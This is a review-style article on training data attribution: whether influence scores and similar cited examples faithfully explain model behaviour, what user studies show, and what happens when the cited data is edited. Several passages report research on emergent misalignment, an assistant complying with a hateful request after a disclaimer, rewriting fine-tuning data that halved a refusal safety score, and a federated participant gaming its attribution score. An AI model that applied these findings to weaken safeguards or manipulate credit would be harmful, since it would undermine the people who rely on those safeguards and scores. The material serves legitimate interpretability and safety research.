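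This is good evidence about which document contains the fact, but weaker evidence about which document caused the answer. The models trained on several versions of each article, and nobody retrained them without one version to see whether the answer changed. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier warn that a high rank is not a definite causal claim. They compared their methods only with text search, so the results don't show how well influence functions would work on the disguised questions.

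A judge who rates cited documents for relevance can be misled in the same way as text search. Li, Le and colleagues used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate the top training example for each of 1,000 queries on a scale from 1 to 5. On OLMo-3-7B, the examples chosen by feature similarity averaged 2.83 and those chosen by LoGRA averaged 2.49. Yet feature similarity had about a quarter of LoGRA's tail-patch score, which means its examples did less to change OLMo's answers.

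The judge is given only the query, its answer and the cited examples, with no information about the model's parameters or training run. If a different model had produced the same answer after training on other data, the judge would give the same cited example the same rating. A relevance rating would therefore fail the randomisation test completely, so it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. LoRIF did best on both measures, with a relevance rating of 3.04, so explanations can be both plausible and faithful. But the relevance rating alone would have put feature similarity ahead of LoGRA.

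Training examples that look irrelevant to a query can be the interesting ones. LoRIF and LoGRA both ranked one training conversation first for many queries about sensitive subjects, including one about a legal negligence case. In that conversation, a user asks for a hateful monologue under a fictional pretext, and the assistant voices concern, adds a disclaimer and writes it anyway. Feature similarity never selected this conversation because it has little surface resemblance to those queries. Li, Le and colleagues suggest that the model learned a general habit of adding a disclaimer and then complying. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by retraining the model without the conversation, and an example can also rank first for many queries because its gradient is unusually large.

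### Participants who raise their own scores

All these tests assume that nobody is trying to influence the scores, which becomes doubtful once money depends on them. In federated learning, several organisations train one model together without sharing their data. Each sends parameter updates to a central server, which can score each participant's contribution. A group of hospitals might use such scores to divide payments.

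Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, found that one participant can raise its own score considerably by manipulating what it sends. They simulated ten participants and let the one with the lowest score do this. Across nine combinations of dataset and network, it moved from tenth place to between second and seventh. The scoring method averaged each participant's contribution over many possible groups, and leave-one-out scores gave a similar result.

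The ranks are better evidence than the reported shares of credit because Gao and colleagues subtract the lowest score before calculating the shares. The lowest-scoring contributor therefore gets a share of about zero, even if the actual contribution was large.

The paper describes the model's accuracy as nearly unchanged. Accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points in six of the nine cases, but in the other three it rose by 7 points or fell by about 4. Monitoring accuracy would still not reliably expose the manipulation, since cruder attempts at cheating usually lowered accuracy more. A standard defence that discards unusual updates did not help either. It identified the manipulator less often than random guessing would.

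The scoring method scores the updates that participants send, and the manipulated updates may have looked helpful by that standard, so the method did not necessarily miscalculate. The mistake is to read the score as the value of the participant's own data. Other participants' shares changed too, and most of them lost credit even though their data stayed the same. Participants who already ranked high gained little or nothing from the manipulation, so those who contribute least have the most reason to try it.

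## Do cited examples help people judge or predict a model?

An attribution method can pass all of these tests and still produce a list that is useless to its reader. Finding out requires experiments with people, and these measure different things, including whether people like an explanation and whether they can predict what the model will do, notice its errors, rely on it only when it is right, or find a hidden flaw in it.

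Faithfulness matters more for some of these outcomes than for others. People can like an explanation even if it is false. To notice an error, people mostly need to know the right answer, so a well-chosen example can help even if the model never trained on it. The same is true of relying on a model to the right degree, though knowing how often the model gets similar cases wrong also helps.

To predict a model's behavior or find a hidden flaw in it, a person needs true beliefs about the model, but not necessarily about its training. For example, someone who has seen a network call several small antelopes "deer" can predict its next mistake without knowing which training photographs caused it.

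### Better estimates of house prices

Property valuers price a house by looking up what similar houses sold for and adjusting for the differences. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Comparables XAI*, turned this into a way of explaining a model. They recruited 330 people online and asked them to estimate house prices or salaries with the help of one to four similar cases. Participants saw each case's attributes, its true value and the model's prediction for it. They were split into four groups:

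- The first group saw the cases and a weighted average of their values.
- The second saw an estimate from a straight-line formula fitted to the cases.
- The third saw each case's value adjusted for its differences from the house or job in question, using a linear approximation of the model.
- The fourth saw similar adjustments broken into small steps that follow the model's own predictions. In one example, a smaller living area takes $76,800 off the price, and a better condition then adds $2,800.

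The fourth group's estimates were closer to the true values than those of the other three groups, which did about equally well. Yet the groups barely differed in how helpful or easy to use they found the explanations, so ratings like these are a poor guide to whether an explanation improves decisions. More examples didn't always help, since accuracy improved from one case to two but fell from three to four.

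Every group saw examples, so the experiment shows that adjustments make similar cases more useful, but it doesn't show that similar cases are more useful than no examples. Participants also estimated the true value rather than the model's prediction, so they could do well by learning about house prices without learning anything about the model.

In a preliminary study with 25 students, some participants used the cases to learn about the model. One noticed that the model had priced all the similar houses too low and raised their own estimate to compensate. Others found this hard when the model had priced some houses too high and others too low.

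### Looking at what the model does

In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested what people had learned about the model. They generated pictures of two imaginary animals that differ in leg position. In the training pictures, colour and body shape also correlated somewhat with the type of animal, so the network learned to use them too. Participants had to say whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network's answers.

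Sixt and colleagues knew the right answers because they could change one attribute at a time and measure the effect. Changing the legs flipped the network's prediction in 42 percent of pictures, changing the colour in 7 percent, and changing the background in 3 percent. The background's effect had no consistent direction, so they counted it as irrelevant.

The study recruited 240 people and kept 192, excluding those whose written answers showed copying or a serious misunderstanding. Each person saw one of three displays. The table gives the percentage of correct answers; guessing would give 50%.

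| Display | All five attributes | Legs | Colour | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pictures sorted by the network's score | 80.8 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 95.8 |
| Pictures altered step by step to change the network's answer | 84.5 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 79.0 |
| Pictures with highlighted regions for "concepts" found in the network | 32.2 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 18.6 |

The sorted pictures were meant as a baseline, since they show only inputs and the network's outputs. Participants did no better overall with the altered pictures. These made it easier to spot the role of the legs and the colour, but they also changed the background slightly, and some participants took this to mean that the network used the background.

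This baseline is a demanding standard for example-based explanations. It needs no gradients, Hessian or retraining, and every score in it is a fact about the model. If a list of influential training examples can't help people more than a sorted grid of pictures, the extra computation is hard to justify for this purpose.

The grid worked badly for colour, partly because many participants expected any attribute that mattered to fit every picture. One participant argued that colour could not matter because there were blue animals of both kinds. But a network can use colour as a weak clue and still produce many exceptions. A display of five training examples would make it even harder to tell a tendency from a rule.

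Asking people to predict the network's answers to new pictures would have tested prediction more directly. Sixt and colleagues decided against it because participants in an earlier study had found the task very hard. None of the other experiments in this section used it either, so they provide no direct evidence that cited examples help people predict a model.

### Finding a flaw without knowing what to look for

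Sixt and colleagues told participants which five attributes to consider, but a developer inspecting an unfamiliar model has no such list. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this harder problem in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained some networks normally and others on images with an artificial shortcut, such as a text tag that appeared only in images of one class. A network that learns this shortcut assigns almost any image with the tag to that class.

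In their experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, judged networks that recognise dog breeds. They rated how likely they were to recommend each network, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only some participants about possible shortcuts. Some participants saw training images ranked by influence, others saw concept scores, and a control group saw only the network's predictions. Concept scores measure how strongly a class depends on a feature that someone has chosen to test, such as the tag. The table gives median ratings.

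| Network | Warned about shortcuts? | Predictions only | Influence ranking | Concept scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | No | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Normal | Yes | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| With shortcut | No | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| With shortcut | Yes | 4 | 3 | 2 |

People who saw influence rankings gave the normal and flawed networks the same median rating, whether or not they had been warned. Without a warning, the rankings made people more cautious than predictions alone did, but equally cautious about both networks. Only people who had been warned and saw concept scores clearly rejected the flawed network.

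One reason is that an influence ranking explains the output for one chosen image. If that image has no tag, the top-ranked training images may look normal. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that a developer has to already suspect the tag, pick a test image that contains it, and notice that the top-ranked training images contain it too.

The rankings can look better when the model is worse. In related tests on medical X-rays, the top-ranked training images shared the test image's label more often for flawed networks than for normal ones. This is probably because the top-ranked images for a tagged test image are also tagged, and all tagged images share one label. Adebayo and colleagues warn that this could create false confidence. It is also another reason to distrust the identical class test as a measure of faithfulness.

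However, the participants saw influences computed on a linear model trained to imitate each network, because Adebayo and colleagues worried that influence functions are inaccurate for deep networks. The linear model's outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the network's, so the imitation was imperfect. The resulting rankings agreed fairly well with those from representer values and TracIn, with average rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.76, but nobody retrained a network to check them.

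The rating scale also measures only indirectly whether people found the flaw. In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that people would call a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased, so some of Adebayo and colleagues' participants may have noticed the shortcut and not minded. The experiment is good evidence that giving people an influence ranking doesn't make them reject a flawed model, but weaker evidence that the ranking contained no sign of the flaw.

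### Deciding when to overrule the model

Many people who use a model have to decide case by case whether to accept its answer, but have no say in whether it is deployed. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied such case-by-case decisions with 26 people, most of whom had plenty of machine learning experience. Half judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and half guessed someone's profession from a short biography.

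Each participant first made 16 decisions alone, then made them again while thinking aloud, this time with the model's prediction and an explanation. For eight of the decisions, the explanation showed how much each feature or word had counted toward the prediction. For the other eight, it showed the two most similar training examples, with the true answer and the model's prediction for each. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

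| Who decided | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Participant alone | 61.1 | 60.0 |
| Participant with model and feature weights | 60.6 | 64.4 |
| Participant with model and similar examples | 71.1 | 71.2 |

People shown similar examples did better than people deciding alone and better than the model alone. Feature weights and similar examples both helped when the model was right. When it was wrong, feature weights made people more likely to make the same mistake than if they had decided alone, but similar examples did not. Chen and colleagues treat these results as exploratory because the study had so few participants, and the gain from examples over deciding alone was statistically significant only for professions.

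The benefit seems to have come mainly from seeing where the model had failed before. The totals below come from the paper's counts for the 78 decisions in which people saw similar examples and the model was wrong.

| Model's predictions for the two similar examples | Decisions | Participant was right |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 23 | 20 (87 percent) |
| One wrong | 22 | 5 (23 percent) |
| Both right | 33 | 9 (27 percent) |

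People used the two examples to judge how accurate the model was on similar cases. They usually overruled the model, correctly, when both of its predictions on the examples were wrong, but mostly accepted its mistaken answer when both were right. A single wrong prediction apparently didn't stop them from following the model.

None of this depends on what the model learned from the two examples, which Chen and colleagues chose by comparing inputs. The examples also taught people about the task. One participant changed their answer from "psychologist" to "teacher" after a similar biography showed that an organisation it mentioned was related to teaching.

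No group saw the model's predictions without an explanation, so the comparison with deciding alone mixes the effect of the examples with the effect of the predictions. The comparison between examples and feature weights is fairer because the same people used both, but its result may not hold for other tasks. Chen and colleagues report that Wang and Yin found examples less useful than feature weights for helping people rely on a model appropriately, while other studies found that examples helped people detect errors. Those studies used different kinds of examples and data.

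### When examples make mistakes look reasonable

Similar examples can also make people more forgiving of errors. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) reports two experiments with a total of 349 people on a network that reads handwritten digits. People who saw similar training images beside the network's answer rated its wrong answers as more correct. Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, likewise found that explanations affected only how people saw the errors. The two papers share much of their title and design, so they may not be independent evidence.

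If a network reads an untidy 4 as a 9, and the display shows three similar 9s, the mistake seems understandable. *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022) reports that participants in the earlier studies judged such errors less harshly but still recognised them as errors.

Ford and Keane studied what happens when people can't easily judge the images themselves. They showed 96 English speakers a network's answers for ordinary digits and for digits in Kannada, an Indian script, with three similar training images for each answer. Participants first saw a typical image of every digit, then rated how strongly they agreed that each answer was correct and how helpful the examples were. The first two rows leave out neutral ratings.

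| | Ordinary digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that people accepted | almost 100 percent | 90 percent |
| Wrong answers that people rejected | 77 percent | 43 percent |
| Helpfulness of examples for wrong answers (1 to 5) | 3.49 | 3.71 |

People accepted more than half of the network's mistakes with the unfamiliar script, yet they rated the examples for those mistakes as moderately helpful. They spent roughly 15 seconds on wrong answers in both scripts, so they didn't seem to notice that they needed to look harder at the unfamiliar one.

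Every participant saw examples, so Ford and Keane can't tell whether the examples made people more likely to accept mistakes or just didn't help. But three similar images did not make up for not knowing the script. To reject a wrong answer, people have to know how much a digit can vary before it becomes a different digit, and three images that resemble the network's mistake don't show that.

### Most studies showed similar cases

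Only Adebayo and colleagues showed people training examples ranked by estimated influence, and they estimated that influence on a linear copy of the network. The other studies showed similar cases or, in the baseline used by Sixt and colleagues, pictures sorted by the model's score.

| Study | What people saw | Comparison without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Similar houses or jobs | None |
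| Sixt and colleagues | Pictures sorted by the model's score | None |
| Adebayo and colleagues | Training images ranked by influence on a copy | A group that saw only predictions |
| Chen and colleagues | Two similar training cases | The same people deciding without the model |
| *Play MNIST For Me!* | Similar training images | People who saw no examples |
| Ford and Keane | Three similar training images | None |

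Papers don't always distinguish examples that influenced a model from examples the model treats as similar. Ford and Keane say their images influenced the network's classification, but their method chose the images for their similarity, using information from the network about which features mattered. The images may accurately show what the network treats as alike. But a reader who takes the description literally will think the network would have answered differently without them, which nobody tested.

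### Could a familiar example be worse than no explanation?

Suppose the network from the antelope case calls an antelope "deer". A similarity search might return three photographs of deer that look like it, and a reader might conclude that the network confused two similar animals. A method that found the mislabelled antelopes would point to a fault in the data instead. The deer photographs could do more harm than no explanation, because they give the reader a reason to stop looking for the cause.

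The digit experiments support part of this argument, since people found errors more acceptable when they saw similar images than when they saw none. Chen and colleagues' results also support it. In the 33 decisions where participants saw two correct predictions and the model was wrong, they mostly followed the model. The concept displays that Sixt and colleagues tested misled many people. About four in five people who saw them said that the network used the background, and their answers overall were worse than guessing.

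But Chen and colleagues also found that similar examples improved decisions overall. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends partly on how often the model is wrong. Suppose examples lead people to accept 90 percent of the model's right answers instead of 85 percent, and 60 percent of its wrong answers instead of 50 percent. The share of correct decisions then rises by about 4 percentage points if the model is right 95 percent of the time, but falls by 1 point if it is right only 60 percent of the time. Experiments usually include far more errors than a working model would make, so their overall results may not hold in everyday use. The balance also shifts if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

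None of these results shows that unfaithfulness causes the harm. The digit images made the network's errors look better even though they may have been faithful to what it treats as similar. To isolate the effect of faithfulness, researchers would have to compare three groups that see the same errors from the same model: one shown training examples whose influence retraining has confirmed, one shown merely similar examples, and one shown no examples. This is feasible for a small network, but none of these studies did it.

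Until someone does, the risk seems greatest for people who can't judge the cases themselves, as with the Kannada digits. Showing the true label and the model's prediction beside each example is a sensible precaution, because that helped Chen and colleagues' participants catch mistakes. It won't help if the model is right about all the examples shown.

### What practitioners want from attribution

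Attribution research mostly aims to score single training examples by the effect of removing them. *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with ten people who build or use machine-learning systems in areas such as health care, recruitment and self-driving cars. None of them had heard of training data attribution.

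The four who only used such systems mainly wanted to know when to trust an answer and how to ask better questions. A doctor was interested in cases similar to the current patient but said there was hardly any time to look at explanations. The property valuers whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed also wanted similar cases, because they already use them in their work. Similarity search may suit these users better than a ranking by influence, as long as nobody claims the cases caused the model's answer.

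The six developers cared far more about training data because they spent much of their time collecting and cleaning it. They traced many of their models' faults to wrong or missing labels, inconsistent formats, or differences between the training data and the data the model received in use. One developer doubted they could learn much from a single example in a large dataset and wanted to look at collections of examples instead.

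*Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues, 2024) draws on the same interviews and adds a survey of 31 developers, who tried a mock debugging tool on two mistakes, one by a bird classifier and one by a credit-scoring model. For each mistake, the developers could choose how many training examples to see, which change to those examples the scores should describe, and which measure of the model's behaviour to use.

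| Setting | What developers chose |
|---|---|
| Number of examples | Ten: 64 percent; three to nine: 36 percent; one or two: none |
| Change to the examples | More weight: 39 percent; removal: 38 percent; a different label: 23 percent |
| Measure of behaviour | Loss: 48 percent; probability of the true class: 26 percent; probability of the predicted class: 26 percent |

The tool allowed at most ten examples, so some developers might have wanted more, although several said the group should stay small enough to inspect. Developers wanted groups because one example can't show whether a suspected cause is real. Their choices of change and measure were spread too evenly to show a clear favourite. Nobody chose the effect on the loss of removing a single example, which is the combination studied in most attribution research.

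Developers often chose a change based on what they thought had gone wrong. Someone who suspects a wrong label wants to know what correcting it would do, while someone who suspects that a class is too rare wants to know what adding examples of it would do. Two developers can therefore need different scores for the same mistake, which is the user's side of the specification problem that Li and colleagues describe.

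Many developers thought the training set was not varied enough and proposed collecting new data. A ranking of existing examples can't include photographs missing from the dataset. The mock tool could only simulate new data by giving existing examples ten times their usual weight, which doesn't show how adding a missing kind of example would change the model.

These are preferences, and the experiments above show that people can like explanations that don't help them. The developers were using an unfamiliar tool on invented scenarios, and some just tried every setting and submitted the one that raised the model's accuracy most. But several of their requests make sense with any tool. They wanted to be sure that fixing one mistake wouldn't make the model worse elsewhere, and some wanted to start from a group of similar mistakes, because a single mistake may come from a wider problem.

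## Does changing the cited examples change the model as predicted?

A developer who believes an explanation can delete, relabel, reweight or rewrite the cited examples and retrain the model. If the model then changes as the scores predicted, the explanation has passed a practical test. But changing the data can also improve the model for reasons that have little to do with the explanation, as in the oldest version of this test.

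### Repairing wrong labels

Yeh and colleagues flipped 40 percent of the labels on the car and horse photographs in CIFAR-10 and trained a logistic regression on them, which classified only 55 percent of test images correctly. A simulated user then checked a fraction of the training images and corrected any wrong labels, and the researchers retrained the classifier. They compared three ways of ordering the images for checking: by the size of each image's representer coefficient for its own label, by influence function, and at random. The first two found about the same number of wrong labels, and both did better than random order. Test accuracy after retraining was higher with the representer coefficients, so the wrong labels found that way may have been more damaging.

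However, sorting the images by loss gives the same ranking without the representer theorem. If the classifier gives an image's own label a probability of p, the size of the coefficient is (1 − p)/(2λn) and the loss is −log p, and both fall as p rises. The experiment therefore shows that images with a high loss often have wrong labels.

Sui and colleagues repeated the test with 20 to 30 percent of labels flipped, on the same two kinds of photograph, on film reviews and on credit records. They ranked each example by its effect on the model's prediction for that same example. After checking 40 percent of the photographs, their method, local Jacobian expansion, had found about 60 more wrong labels than representer values, a lead of 3 percent. For film reviews the lead was about 35 labels, or 1 percent. They could not apply representer values to the credit model, but their method did slightly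 better there than influence functions. These margins are too small to be a good basis for choosing between the methods, though all the methods clearly beat random checking.

Success at label repair is weak evidence of faithfulness because rankings by coefficient or self-effect don't depend on the output being explained. An image ranks the same whether the model has mistaken an antelope for a deer or a car for a horse. A score that flags unusual examples can find wrong labels without explaining either mistake. The repair also improves accuracy simply because the labels become correct, and nobody compares the improvement with a predicted amount.

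Randomly flipped labels are also easier to find than many real labeling errors. If most photographs of an antelope beside a zebra had the label "zebra", a network could learn that rule and fit those photographs well. Their loss would then be low, so ranking examples by loss would not reveal them, even though they would cause the network's mistakes on similar photographs.

### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same examples

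In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence scores predict what happens when a developer changes the instruction-response pairs used to fine-tune a language model. They studied abstention, in which the model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer, such as how long it will be before AI takes over the world. They used EK-FAC to estimate each training example's influence on the probability of suitable abstentions to 300 such questions. They took the 1,600 examples with the highest scores and the 1,600 with the lowest, each group 2.5 percent of the data, and changed one group at a time. Every retraining run started from the same base model and used the same data order.

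The cited examples make sense to a reader. In one high-scoring example, a user asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response explains that it can't give one for a fictional character. In a low-scoring example, a user asks whether two obscure pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the response compares them anyway. A reader could easily believe that the first example taught the model to abstain and the second taught it to bluff.

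If the scores are faithful to the model, deleting the low-scoring examples should make it abstain more, and so should doubling the weight of the high-scoring ones. Neither change reliably increased abstention in any of the four models. Some changes had the opposite effect to the one predicted, and varying the weight did not produce a consistent trend.

Rewriting the examples worked much better. Luo and colleagues kept the instructions but replaced the responses with abstentions. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model then abstained.

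| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | High-scoring examples rewritten | Low-scoring examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Replacing the responses with ones that encourage answering had the opposite effect. But the models did not get much better at telling when to abstain. For OLMo2-7B, rewriting the low-scoring examples left the share of correct decisions at 70 percent, so the model added about one needless abstention for every correct one.

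The pattern was similar when they tried to change how often OLMo2-7B refuses harmful requests. On HarmBench, the model's safety score was 0.841 with the original data and stayed between 0.806 and 0.863 under every kind of deletion and upweighting. Rewriting the examples with high influence scores to encourage compliance lowered the safety score to 0.416, compared with 0.631 for random examples. On another set of harmful prompts, rewriting random examples lowered the score almost as much as rewriting those with high influence scores (to 0.346 and 0.334, respectively), so influence scores added little there.

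Deletion may have so little effect because many other examples that train the same behavior remain after 2.5 percent of the data is removed. The scores also predict small changes in the probability of a text, which may not necessarily change whether the model abstains. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* gives two other causes of poor results: errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged.

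Rewriting avoids the first problem because it replaces an example's gradient with a new one, whereas deletion only removes the gradient. Luo and colleagues rescored the low-scoring examples with the new responses and found that the average score changed from negative to positive. They also point out that the effect of rewriting doesn't test the original prediction, which was about the original responses.

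So their result supports a narrower claim, that influence scores identify instructions for which a new response has an unusually large effect. In a comparison of nine ways to choose examples for OLMo2-1B, ranking by the size of the influence score and ignoring its sign was one of the two best when the new responses were abstentions. The sign distinguishes examples that encouraged abstention from those that discouraged it, so a developer can succeed with these rewrites while being wrong about what the model learned from the original examples.

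### Bad advice that matters for unknown reasons

Deletion can work when the training data is narrower. Fine-tuning a model on bad advice in one field can make it give harmful answers in others, which is called emergent misalignment. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested whether some bad advice contributes more to this effect than the rest. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice, asked it 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another language model judge the answers. The original model gave acceptable answers more than 95 percent of the time, but after fine-tuning about 45 percent of answers were misaligned.

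They then removed a fifth of the advice and retrained the model, using 12 combinations of starting values and data order for each test. For comparison, they ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier that scores how harmful a text is without using the fine-tuned model.

| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Random | about 45 percent |
| Most influential | about 40 percent |
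| Least influential | almost 55 percent |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47 percent |

The changes don't come from shorter training, since repeating some of the remaining data to keep the number of training steps constant made almost no difference. The scores were also informative between the extremes. When Paulo and colleagues sorted the advice by influence and trained separate models on each tenth, misalignment mostly rose with influence, from about 20 percentage points below the random baseline for the least influential tenth to about 20 points above it for the most influential.

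This is good evidence that the scores capture a real feature of the training process, but the practical benefit was small, because a model that gives misaligned answers 40 percent of the time is no more usable than one that gives them 45 percent of the time.

Paulo and colleagues then looked for what the influential examples had in common. They had a language model rate each piece of advice for wrongness, potential harm, the vulnerability of the user, subtlety and confidence. Influential advice tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but the correlations were moderate. Choosing training data by these ratings changed misalignment less than choosing it by influence did. They conclude that they have no convincing hypothesis about which characteristic of the data is responsible.

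Part of the explanation may be the models rather than the advice. Scores from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. Filtering OLMo's data also worked less well with another model's scores than with OLMo's own. Ratings of how wrong the advice is can't explain these differences, because they are the same whichever model trains on the text.

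A developer can use this ranking to decide which examples to drop, but not to write a rule for the people who will collect the next dataset. The developer also couldn't predict which new piece of advice will do the most harm without computing its score.

### When simply reading the data works better

Finding bad data is a different task from working out which bad data matters most, and it may not require attribution. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless conversations. For each method, they then removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest and retrained the model.

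| Method | Risky examples among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.72 percent |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94 percent |
| EK-FAC influence functions | 4,249 | 12.15 percent |
| Comparison of internal activity | 4,058 | 6.14 percent |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65 percent |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0.00 percent |

The probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. The judge reads each document without access to the fine-tuned model. It still gave the best result, because the risky advice was easy to recognise. Successful filtering alone therefore can't show that a method is faithful to the model.

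Influence functions may have done poorly partly because of how Rosser and Lee set up the calculation. When Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice in equal parts, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly and influence scores separated them less well, yet filtering by influence reduced misalignment at least as much as filtering with WildGuard. Paulo and colleagues' influence scores contrasted aligned with misaligned answers to the same question, which helps cancel features that all the answers share.

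Rosser and Lee's main experiment used ordinary fine-tuning data. They chose seven habits of a fine-tuned OLMo 3 model, including refusing harmful requests, presenting both sides of an argument and telling users that their feelings are valid. They removed the 10 or 25 percent of about 25,000 documents that each method ranked highest. For most habits, this worked no better than removing documents at random, with refusal the main exception. Only about 0.2 percent of the documents contained anything like "your feelings are valid", but removing 10 percent of the data did not make the model say it less.

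They suspect that the model learned most of these habits earlier in training and that fine-tuning only brought them out. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone produced most of the same habits, which fits this idea. An attribution method can only score the documents it searches, so it will return a top five even if the cause lies in an earlier dataset. In that case, a reader would find a conversation containing "your feelings are valid" a convincing explanation, but deleting it would not change the model's habit.

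Reading the cited data was much more useful in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026). OLMo 2 7B began complying with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit, after it was trained on 378,000 pairs of responses. Each pair had one response to imitate and one to avoid. The researchers computed how the model's internal activity differed between complying and refusing, then looked for pairs that differed in the same way. In the top five pairs, the response to imitate complied with a crude or explicit request and the response to avoid refused it, so the labels appeared to be swapped.

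Removing the top 30,000 pairs reduced harmful responses by 63 percent, and swapping the two responses in those pairs reduced them by 78 percent, with a small loss in mathematical ability. The researchers also found that a few of the 20 language models that wrote the training responses were disproportionately responsible. Leaving out all data from the worst four reduced harmful responses by 84 percent. The developer can therefore understand the cause and fix the problem. But the ranking measures similarity of internal activity, and pairs ranked lower might include some that mattered just as much. For the smallest removals, a gradient-based method and a language-model judge both did better than this ranking.

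### Choosing data for the next training run

Developers also use attribution to choose training data without seeking an explanation. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) traces the history of this use, including datamodels that select pretraining text and LESS, which scores fine-tuning examples with first-order gradients. *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning* (2025) ranks worked solutions by whether training on them makes a model more likely to answer mathematics problems correctly or incorrectly. It adds up each solution's influence over many problems, so a solution can rank high without much effect on any particular answer.

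The conditions for a faithful explanation matter less when influence scores only have to select useful training examples. *ZOIF* (2026), which estimates influence for data selection without computing gradients, acknowledges that the classical interpretation assumes a stationary point but treats extra training to get closer to one as optional. That is reasonable for data selection, but the same scores would need more support if someone used them to explain what the model had learned.

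In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) show how much of the influence calculation can be dropped when selecting training examples. They first replace the loss on a test example with a measure of how strongly the model's internal activity points in a chosen direction, such as one associated with "evil" answers. This avoids relying on a single test question, which tends to favour training examples with similar wording. On four datasets that cause emergent misalignment, this worked better than ordinary influence functions. Training on the full insecure-code dataset gave an "evil" score of about 1 percent, while training on a subset selected by influence gave about 10 percent.

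Kowal and colleagues then simplify the formula. They ignore curvature and how the parameters connect one input to another, and finally drop the comparison with what the model would have said anyway. The resulting score measures only resemblance, meaning how far the model's activity on a training text points in the "evil" direction. Scoring 1,000 examples this way took 57 seconds, compared with 1,161 for influence functions. When they filtered a public collection of assistant conversations, this simplest score gave the best results. *Concept Influence* reports that a model trained on the 5 percent of data the score ranked safest matched the ability of one trained on all the data, with a substantially lower "evil" score.

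### Useful scores and understandable explanations

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, argue that researchers should judge attribution by its use in deciding what text to train on. They want developers to go beyond ranking documents, because a ranking is useful only for the training run that produced it. Developers should identify the property that makes some documents useful, turn it into a rule, and test the rule on new data against methods that need fewer resources, such as text classifiers. A fair comparison must also count the resources used to discover the rule.

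Matlin and colleagues' main example is work by Coalson and colleagues on toxic language in a small model. Deleting the 10 percent of documents with the highest influence reduced toxicity by at most 10 percent. Deleting half reduced it by 33 percent but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. The high document scores came from a mix of toxic passages, common words that happened to match, and odd words in harmless text. Separating these and suppressing about 2 percent of individual tokens (words or parts of words) during training reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10. Understanding why the documents scored highly led to a much better intervention, but Matlin and colleagues note that nobody has tested the rule for suppressing tokens on a different corpus or compared it with a simple classifier using the same amount of compute.

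They distinguish five questions and say what an answer to each leaves open.

| Question | Evidence needed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Which data contributed? | Attribution scores for a stated behaviour and change | Whether that data will be useful in later training |
| What might explain the contribution? | Inspection of the data and of rival explanations | Whether the model really depended on that property |
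| Does the pattern predict new cases? | Predictions tested on fresh evidence | Whether predicting scores also predicts the effect of changing data |
| Does changing the data help? | A controlled comparison that includes side effects | Whether the reason for the change was right |
| How does the data shape the model's computation? | A separately tested account of the mechanism | Which data to use next |

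The bad-advice study shows that a useful score does not imply that we understand how a model learned. Even a correct account of how a model learned may not help us choose what to train it on next. For example, the photographs that most helped a model learn to recognise antelopes may be of no further use in training it. Matlin and colleagues make this point about pretraining, where a document's value depends on what the model has already learned.

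Their proposal therefore can't replace tests of faithfulness. If a rule derived from attribution beats a classifier, developers have a good reason to use the rule, but the explanation behind it could still be wrong. Suppose developers remove overconfident advice from the training data and misalignment falls. The overconfident examples may also have been longer or more obviously wrong, and either property could have contributed to the misalignment. A better test would be to rewrite the advice in a hesitant tone, keep its content the same and retrain. If misalignment still fell, that would be evidence that overconfidence was part of the cause.
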